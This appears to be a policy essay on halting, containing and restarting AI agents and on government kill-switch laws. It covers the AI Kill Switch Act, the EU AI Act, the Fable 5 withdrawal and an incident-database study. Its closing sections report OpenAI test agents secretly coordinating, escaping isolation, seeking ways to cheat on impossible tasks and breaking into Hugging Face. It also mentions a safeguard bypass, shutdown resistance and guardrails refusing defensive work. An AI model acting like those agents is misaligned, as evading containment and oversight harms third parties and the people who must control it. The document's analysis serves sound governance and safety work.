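Halting an agent and containing it overlap in practice. Freezing an agent's actions and revoking its credentials both halt and contain it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* advises developers to prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible", which suggests using them during an incident as well as before it. A company that can afford only one should probably choose containment for agents that can do irreversible damage in a single action. Containment also makes every later stop easier, since an agent with access to two services leaves only two places to clean up. Halting matters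 more for an agent that does its damage gradually and within its permissions.

### When to restart

The quickest way to restart an agent is to restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state from before the trouble, but this can repeat the damage. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that sends Bob $500 under a unique reference number, then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service's garbled reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays Bob again. Banks catch duplicate payments by their reference numbers, but the model makes up a new number for the second payment, so Bob gets $1,000.

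In tests with a simulated bank, all ten runs restored from a checkpoint paid twice, while none of the ten runs without a checkpoint did. A restored agent could also reuse a manager's single-use approval if the service checked only that the approval was genuine, not whether it had already been used. Zheng and colleagues propose, but haven't yet built, a separate log of irreversible actions, so that a restored agent that tries to repeat a payment gets the old receipt instead.

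Two people restarting an agent at the same moment can cause a similar problem. Khan found that when several processes resumed the same paused approval at the same time, the approved action usually happened once for each process. The shop should settle everything on its list of unfinished work, then have only one person start the agent afresh.

Before that, the shop needs to know what went wrong. Aviation regulators offer a useful standard for how much. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and lifted the order in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. After two battery incidents in 2013, the FAA let the Boeing 787 return once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. In both cases it required proof that the risk was gone. As Perez points out, neither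 order set a date for the return or made it depend on the accident investigation being finished.

This matters for AI agents because people may never find out exactly why a model misread a policy. The shop can still work out how the bad refunds got through and block that route, for instance by having the payment service reject any refund without a matching return.

Then the shop has to test the fix. The agent got ten of 40 claims wrong on Friday. If it now gets 40 test claims right, its true error rate could still be as high as 7%, since an agent with that rate would pass that test about one time in 20. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the shop needs 299 correct claims in a row. The tests should include Friday's ten bad claims, but an agent that passes only those may just have learned those answers.

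Cloudflare's experience shows why a planned fix isn't enough. The company had a similar outage on November 18, seventeen days before the one in December. It had already designed changes that it believed would have reduced the damage, but hadn't finished installing them when it pushed out the next update. After the second outage, it froze all changes to its network until better safeguards were in place. Cloudflare later reported in *Code Orange Fail Small complete* that it had finished the work that would have avoided both outages.

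A named person should therefore approve the restart in writing, ideally with the second approver recommended earlier. The record should state the cause, the fix installed, the test results and what would make the shop stop the agent again. The agent can return to service gradually. Anthropic brought back its withdrawn models in stages, and the shop could have a clerk approve each of the agent's first 299 refunds, which would take about 15 days.

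## Whether governments should be able to order a stop

The kettle shop can decide for itself when to stop and restart its refund agent. A government could require companies to be able to stop their systems, as fire codes require buildings to have exits. It could also let an official order a particular stop. If the law only requires companies to have a switch, a company may have an excellent one and choose not to use it. If the law only lets officials order stops, an official may order one that the company can't carry out, or can carry out only by stopping far more than the official wanted, which is roughly what happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

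### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. According to Perez, it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with added filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it, through a programme run with the government.

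On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify security weaknesses and demonstrate how to exploit them. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it withdrew both models from everyone.

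The department used export controls, which normally limit what companies may supply to foreigners. It never published the order, and Perez found no stated legal basis for it. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

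Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the method the researchers had demonstrated. The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the order.

So a government can already get a powerful model switched off without a law written for the purpose. But the stop was badly aimed, because an order about foreigners also cut off Americans, including the cyber-defenders the Mythos programme was supposed to help. It is hard to tell whether the stop was justified, because the government disclosed no specific security finding and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. The models came back once the company had blocked one method, which suggests that the problem was narrow, but blocking that method might have taken longer without the order.

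Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump had signed a week earlier, gave the department no such power. It expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models, and Perez notes that it doesn't establish who may halt one. OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month, under protest, after the government asked it to. The government had only voluntary agreements to rely on when it made the request.

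### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would address both questions. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others online, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. Bhargava, a lawyer, told TechTarget that few companies would reach the revenue threshold, which should reassure everyday deployers. The kettle shop would have no new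 duties, though the developer of its model might. A developer that only publishes its model for download probably wouldn't be covered, since it doesn't offer a hosted service, and it couldn't switch off other people's copies anyway.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing outputs, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling a capability, or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version.

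The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the required stops after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
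- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last of these means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, altering safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The definition doesn't require any risk, although Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarised it for Reuters as a risky action that the developer didn't intend. If the refund agent ran on a covered model and approved refunds to win good reviews, that would count as a loss-of-control scenario because the agent would be pursuing an unintended goal.

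A definition this broad could produce a lot of paperwork, because companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days. Suppose operators send a popular model's agents a million stop orders a day, and the agents disobey 0.1% of them, a rate in line with the better models in *ShutdownMod*. If only one in a hundred of those 1,000 failures counted as an incident, the company would have to send the department ten reports a day. Any emergency order has to be proportionate, so the Secretary presumably couldn't shut down a whole model over minor incidents, but that limit is a poor substitute for clearly defining what can trigger an order.

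The bill's text also requires an incident to have happened before the Secretary can act, whereas Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". This requirement matters less than it might seem, because concealment and loss of control count as incidents by themselves, so the Secretary needn't wait for anyone to die.

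After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check this by audit or inspection and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

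The bill sets no expiry for an order and no test for lifting one. The offshore oil rules at least specify who decides when work may resume.

Penalties are up to $2 million a day for breaking the law and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. These are large sums for a company near the $500 million threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its model. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, would lose more revenue by obeying a full shutdown order than the department could fine it for refusing. The Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce the order, which is probably the stronger threat.

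### Two events the bill might not have covered

The bill might not have applied to either of the events that made lawmakers want it. In June, the government was reacting to news that researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards. That fits none of the four kinds of incident, since nobody had been hurt and the model hadn't pursued a goal of its own. The Commerce Department could presumably still use export controls in such a case, again without explanation.

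It is less clear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model the company hadn't released, while the bill excludes testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The government could reasonably argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents that have got into another company's machines have left theirs. However, the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. Congress could fix this with one sentence, for instance by ending the exemption once a system reaches anything outside the test.

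At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. In August Lieu told CNBC that Congress needed to pass it by the end of the year because leading models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks (Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The idea will probably survive, because Lieu will then be fourth in the leadership of a Democratic House.

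### Other American proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues list Lieu's bill, Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, as recent proposals to require kill switches. They say some of these proposals would also authorise officials to order that the switches be used. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, from September 2025, defined a "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior", the latter meaning attempts by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators. That bill would have obliged developers of advanced AI to take part in an evaluation programme under the Secretary of Energy.

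In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that required the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom revived the idea in a September 2026 executive order, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains that the order asked experts to consider a shutoff and independent audits, but didn't require a shutoff.

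The experts' recommendations, released on November 18, go much further. They would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

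California's proposed power is for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Lieu's federal bill doesn't require a refusal. Waiting for a refusal respects the company's better knowledge of its own system, but it uses up time, and a slow or confused company may never clearly refuse. A good statute would treat failure to act by a deadline as a refusal.

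The panel also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. The shorter deadline might let the state catch a problem while it is still spreading, though neither deadline would let an official interrupt a fast-moving one.

None of this was law in early December. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Congress might limit what states can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas including incident reporting and outside audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since published an outline that would keep state laws where they protect people better than federal law. Lieu also wants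 federal rules to be a minimum.

There is a case for a single federal holder, and Lieu has asked the industry whether it would rather deal with the federal government or with 50 states. If every state could order a stop, and each independently had a 1% chance a year of ordering one without good reason, the chance of at least one unjustified stop in a year would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A state's order might apply only to users in that state, but Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in June and may be no better at sorting them by state.

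### The European Union's divided duties

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it, and gives officials separate powers over systems and models.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can use "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the control of electricity or water supplies, so an agent that issues refunds for kettles would almost certainly fall outside the rule.

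Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is quite close to Bruggeman's advice but legally binding. If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend use of the system and notify both the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. For example, if a bank's lending agent started rejecting everybody over sixty, the bank couldn't lawfully leave it running until the end of the quarter. It seems right to place this duty on the organisation most likely to see the harm, although that organisation may not recognise it as harm.

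The 2024 text of the Act set both duties to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk uses. The EU has since moved to postpone them, to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Once the rules apply, national authorities can also order a supplier to withdraw or recall a dangerous high-risk system.

Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as the one behind the refund agent. Constantin reports that the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model since August 2, 2026. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and can accept binding promises instead of a withdrawal. This process suits a model with persistent defects but is much too slow for an agent that is deleting records. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover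 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to the maximum penalty under Lieu's bill for 75 days of defiance.

Withdrawing a model from the EU market also leaves it running everywhere else. If the refund agent's developer did this, the agent would keep working as before for a shop in Ohio.

### Asia, Britain and Perez's survey

Perez also cites South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which has an "emergency shutdown" provision for services of this kind. China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Those rules mostly concern illegal content, but suspending a service would also halt any agents that rely on it.

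*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The headline quotes a warning that Britain would still face superintelligent systems "created in the US". This is a fair objection to a switch meant to protect the country from foreign AI, but a much weaker one to a switch for agents used in British banks and hospitals, because a British regulator could reach those agents through the organisations that use them.

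| Measure | Must the company be able to stop? | May an official order a stop? | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US export controls, as used in June | No | Yes, by restricting who may have access | In force, and the June order lifted |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Homeland Security, after a covered incident | In committee |
| California panel's recommendations | Yes | The state, if the company refuses to act | No bill yet |
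| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | National authorities | Due in August 2026, with postponement to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No explicit duty | The Commission | In force since August 2, 2026 |

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. Many of the rest are advice. For example, the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends a way to deactivate a misbehaving system, but companies can ignore that recommendation. American state laws on AI mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose information, and give nobody the power to interrupt a running system.

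Perez found that even among the seven binding instruments, none fully sets out how the different owners of a system should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, and when the system may run again. Lieu's bill covers evidence fairly well but covers coordination and restarting badly.

A company can fill some of these gaps by contract. TechTarget's interviewer noted that some businesses already write provisions resembling a kill switch into their agreements with AI vendors. Without any action by Congress, the kettle shop could require its developer and its courier to answer a stop request within an hour.

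### Why a company may stop too late

The main argument for giving officials a kill switch is Michael Vermeer's point that companies have little incentive to use one. In terms of the earlier threshold for stopping, F ÷ (F + M), the company and the public assign different values to F, the harm from a false stop, and M, the harm from a missed one.

Suppose stopping a widely used model on a false alarm costs its developer $50 million in sales and its customers another $150 million. Failing to stop it when the alarm is real does $5 billion of damage, but the developer bears only $500 million of that, through lawsuits and lost business. Stopping is worthwhile for the developer only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 50 ÷ 550, or about 9%. For everyone together, including the developer, the threshold is 200 ÷ 5,200, or about 4%. If the chance is 6%, the developer will keep the model running,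 although the world would be better off if the model were stopped.

But a developer can also be too quick to stop a model. If hospitals and banks rely on it, a false stop might cost customers $650 million. The threshold that counts everyone's losses then rises to 700 ÷ 5,700, or about 12%, while the developer's stays at 9% because the developer ignores most of its customers' losses. The case for public authority is therefore strongest where customers could manage without the model for a while and the harm from a fault would fall on strangers.

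Better liability rules could also narrow the gap. If courts made the developer pay for the whole $5 billion, its threshold would fall to about 1%, and nobody would need to order it to stop. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and courts take years, so liability can close only part of the gap.

A government order can help a company that wants to stop its agents but fears losing customers to a rival that keeps its agents running. If an official orders every company whose agents have the same fault to stop them, no company gains by refusing to stop. An official who receives reports from several companies may also see a pattern that no single company could see.

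The argument for requiring companies to be able to stop their AI systems is simpler than the argument for letting governments order a stop, and it has fewer opponents. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. In Perez's review of past AI incidents, when the harm was physical or the system was agentic, there was usually no technical way to stop it. When the harm was informational, economic or societal, usually nobody had the legal authority to order a stop. For agents, then, requiring companies to build the switch probably matters more than appointing a new official to order its use.

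### What an official may get wrong

An official knows less about an incident than the company does, which makes it harder to choose the right switch. Blocking an address or an account may be enough when a criminal misuses a commercial model, as Feldgoise and colleagues point out, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may take several broader switches and much more coordination. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. Until then, an official with full legal authority to order a stop wouldn't have known which company to order.

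Information may be hard to get even afterwards. Constantin reports that OpenAI declined when two House Democrats asked for the logs of that incident. Lieu's bill would let Homeland Security subpoena documents and testimony, which is one of its more useful provisions.

The bill's orders also apply to only one kind of owner. The Secretary could order a covered AI company to stop, but not a cloud company that only rents out machines, a network operator or a payment service. In the kettle example, the developer could cut off the refund agent's model by three o'clock, but the payments would still go out at midnight. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at every site where an agent can be halted, together with emergency authority over the infrastructure that agents run on. This would cover more of the switches, but it would also give an official power over far more of the economy.

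Whatever the law provides, someone at a company still has to carry out the order. The German broadcaster DW notes that the Act would continue to rely on the cooperation of private, for-profit companies. Officials have the authority to order a shutdown but not the technical means to carry it out, so an inspector who arrives at a data centre with a court order will need an engineer to explain how to shut the system down.

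Political misuse is a more serious worry. The Secretary of Homeland Security is a political appointee, and "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator" leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Companies would need to be able to suspend any account that they or the Secretary identify as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. A hostile administration might identify a newspaper's or a campaign's account as such a risk. The Secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident, and only in proportion to it, but once companies were able to suspend accounts this way, officials could informally press them to do it. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at a government's request, without being ordered to.

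Secrecy would make abuse harder to detect. The bill exempts non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws. The exemption is reasonable for security flaws, but with it, outsiders might learn about an order only from the report to Congress, which has no deadline and needn't be public.

Officials also have skewed incentives. A minister who fails to stop a disaster may lose office, while an unnecessary stop hurts companies and their customers. Officials may therefore order stops too readily, whereas companies tend to be too reluctant to stop their own agents. Giving all the power to either would leave decisions biased in one direction.

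An American order doesn't bind a foreign company with no business in the United States, and it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Lieu's case for the bill in August was about "closed-weight" models, which their developers keep on their own machines. A domestic law works well on those models when the developer is within its reach, as is the case for many of the most capable systems, but it does little about a rogue copy running in an unknown location.

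### Splitting the power

These problems suggest letting an official order a short stop but requiring somebody else to approve a long one. American safety law has examples of both. Under the Mine Safety and Health Act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order people out of the affected area. When a workplace inspector finds such a danger under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the government has to ask a federal judge for an order. The judge can issue one without hearing the employer first, but it then lasts no more than five days.

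A law on AI could combine these. Suppose an official could pause a model for five days without asking anyone, but needed a judge's approval to extend the pause. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its order by June 17, and Anthropic could have argued then that the bypass was narrow and already known. The judge might still have sided with the government, but both sides would have had to test their claims against evidence two weeks before Fable 5 returned worldwide. A department that expects to explain itself within days is also likely to write a more careful order.

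Lieu's bill is weaker on this point because the company's first appeal goes back to the Secretary who issued the order. If the Secretary doesn't answer the petition within five days, it fails automatically. It would be easy to reverse this so that the order lapses instead. The appeals court is independent, but the bill sets no deadline for its ruling, so a company could be offline for months before it won.

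Judges usually know little about AI, so they would need technical advice from people who don't depend on either side. Such advice is hard to arrange. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relations with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The California panel recommends licensing auditors and considering whether state officials should assign their work, so that a company can't choose its own examiner. Perez would also give supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting evaluators inside the leading companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan. The plan was mainly about the pace of development, but evaluators who already know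 the systems could also brief a judge quickly.

A specialist commission could also hold the power to order a stop. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, describes a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission able to issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. The commission, funded by fees and annual assessments, could also investigate companies, certify independent evaluators and, in limited circumstances, delay expansions of a system's capabilities. It would know more about AI than a judge and might be less exposed to politics than a cabinet secretary. However, it would also certify companies' safety plans, so it might hesitate to halt a system it had recently approved.

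Under any of these arrangements, a company should be able to stop its own system without an official's permission. As with the shop's holders, letting either the company or the government pause the model makes a missed stop less likely. Both should have a say in the restart, with a deadline so that neither can block it by doing nothing. An order should therefore state what would end it, as the orders that grounded the 737 MAX and the 787 eventually did. For Fable 5, the condition could have been a filter that defeated the researchers' method in an independent test.

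## What happened when real AI systems needed stopping

Official orders like the one against Fable 5 are rare, so a harmful AI system usually keeps running until its owner, a court or somebody else steps in. Perez counted how often that happens using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported AI harms and near misses.

### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

The catalogue held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently apply the rules to the other 1,400. Perez settled the disagreements, partly by reading the cases and partly by rules fixed in advance. AI was only incidental to the harm in 187 of the 1,400 incidents, which left 1,213.

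In 972 of those, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended like this:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

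Only the last row covers kill switches in the narrow sense, meaning devices that activate while the harm is happening, and it was the least common. In each of the following three cases, someone with the authority to act did so. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist messages. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

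The distinction between a stop and no stop is unclear, though. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then went back to its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez counts the incident as having no stop. Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Perhaps the difference is that Uber's programme could have killed again, but the robots could also have hit another child.

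### Missing authority or missing means

In 972 incidents, nobody stopped the system. In 340 of these, a way to stop it was available but nobody used it, as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had arranged for one. For these, Perez asked what was missing.

In 506 of the incidents, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make the owner use it. One example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It influenced bail and sentencing decisions in American courts for years despite documented inaccuracy and racial skew, and no institution was responsible for suspending it. In the remaining 126 incidents, the technology to stop the system had not been built. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras didn't distinguish from the bright sky, killing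 the Tesla's driver. Legal authority to stop the car would not have helped without a system that recognised the hazard.

What was missing varied widely with the kind of harm and the system's autonomy. Each of the 632 incidents appears twice in this table, once by harm and once by autonomy.

| Kind of incident | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
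| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System is not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System is an agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row doesn't settle what AI agents need, because Perez's definition of an agent includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Of the 30 agents that lacked a technical stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. The shop can revoke its refund agent's credential right away, but a car that fails to see a lorry needs better sensors. The case for making developers build switches into software agents therefore has to rest mainly on other evidence, such as the tests in which agent frameworks reported a cancellation but kept running.

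Agents were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 23% for systems that assist a decision and 18% for the rest. The difference remained after Perez controlled for the type of harm. Regulators may be warier of machines that act alone, or those machines may pose greater risks. The data can't separate the two explanations.

Shutdown resistance hardly appears in this record. Perez found two cases in 1,213. In 2022 a robotaxi run by Cruise pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is good evidence of a system trying to preserve itself. The experiments described earlier are much better evidence that models sometimes resist shutdown, but in this record, resistance has seldom been why a harmful system kept running.

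### How far to trust the count

The catalogue contains only reported incidents, and a quick, quiet stop gives people little to report. If three stops were missing for every one in the catalogue, the total would be 964 stops in 1,936 incidents, or about half. The true number of missing stops is unknown, but the 80% figure covers only reported incidents and probably overstates how often a harmful system keeps running.

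The coding is another source of error. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but because most incidents had no stop, two coders choosing at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 63% of the time. On whether a stop had been feasible, the models agreed in only 60% of incidents, against about 41% by chance. Perez also picked 24 hard cases on which the models had agreed, reread them, and changed the coding of five. The main result still seems fairly safe, because Perez resolved most of the remaining doubtful cases in favour of there having been a stop. Resolving them the other way raises the share of incidents without a stop to 86%.

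Judgements about what could have happened are less reliable. If a company could have switched off its own system but had no duty to, the stop could be classed as available, or as missing because nobody could compel the company to use it. The models disagreed on this question in 273 of the 972 cases. They also never judged a stop impossible in principle, which is a little suspicious, because with hindsight it is easy to imagine a way of stopping almost anything.

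The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on one coding rule. The rule counts every harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, on the reasoning that victims mainly lack anyone with a duty to take the material down. This rule appears in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the share missing authority would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez acknowledges this, and the rule is defensible, since a platform can delete a fake video once it knows about it. But nobody can reliably screen out such videos beforehand, and a reader who cares more about that would conclude that authority was usually not missing. The results for physical harm and for agents depend much less on the rule.

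### The Hugging Face break-in as a series of chances to stop

The best-documented case of agents that needed stopping came two months after Perez's data end. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

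METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the agents' behaviour but did not examine how the company responded. The account of who noticed what inside OpenAI therefore comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on the same day in August.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did | Step that failed |
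| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board in early July | Passing on the warning |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Deciding |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal server | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed tests on July 7 | Restarting |
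| July 11–13 | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It locked the intruder out without knowing who it was | Reaching the source |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Halting quickly |
| July 23 | Staff reported that they had shut down every run of the main model's family | They found and shut down one more version on July 29 | Checking that everything had stopped |

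The clearest missed chance to stop the agents came on June 27, two weeks before the intrusion. Monitoring had raised an alert, and the people who investigated it correctly linked it to the agents, their message board and their movement through the network, but they let the test continue. Perhaps suspicious network activity didn't look alarming in a test of hacking ability, just as a run of refunds doesn't look alarming in a refund agent. A pause would have lost OpenAI some computing time and delayed a result, so by the earlier formula even a small chance of real trouble would have justified one.

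The company did stop on July 5. Staff removed a login that all the agents had shared, blocked the weakness they had exploited and started again two days later. The first agents in METR's records began running at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and the agents found another way out in roughly three hours. OpenAI's log shows an agent reaching a public website just after midnight.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent stuck on one had little to do except look for a way to cheat, and OpenAI restarted the test without removing that incentive. I suggested earlier that the kettle shop could restart its agent once it had blocked the route that let the bad refunds through.

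### Who stopped the attack

The biggest interruption to the attack may have been an accident. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents using the message board halted simultaneously, and the main coordinators were among them. METR thinks an outside process killed them, since the agents hadn't mentioned running out of time, but it doesn't know which one. The remaining agents were still copying Hugging Face's source code early on July 13.

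Hugging Face ended the intrusion that day by locking the agents out. It also had Modal, a cloud company, close off a customer's system that the agents were using as a base. Some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One thought the error meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait. These measures did not depend on the agents cooperating or on knowing who ran them, but they protected only Hugging Face. OpenAI's tests continued for another six days.

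Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with much of the detection. A language model sorted through the company's security alerts, and connections between several of them exposed the intruder. The company then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to an openly available model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The intruder had spread during a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

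OpenAI took longer to find out that the agents were its own. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. The July 19 alert had no obvious link to Hugging Face because it concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. On July 20, staff investigating that attack found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

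Tracing the intrusion took four days from the public announcement and nine from the start of the intrusion. Each company held part of the evidence, and if they had compared records on July 17, OpenAI might have halted its tests two days sooner, before the agents' attack on its own systems escalated on July 19.

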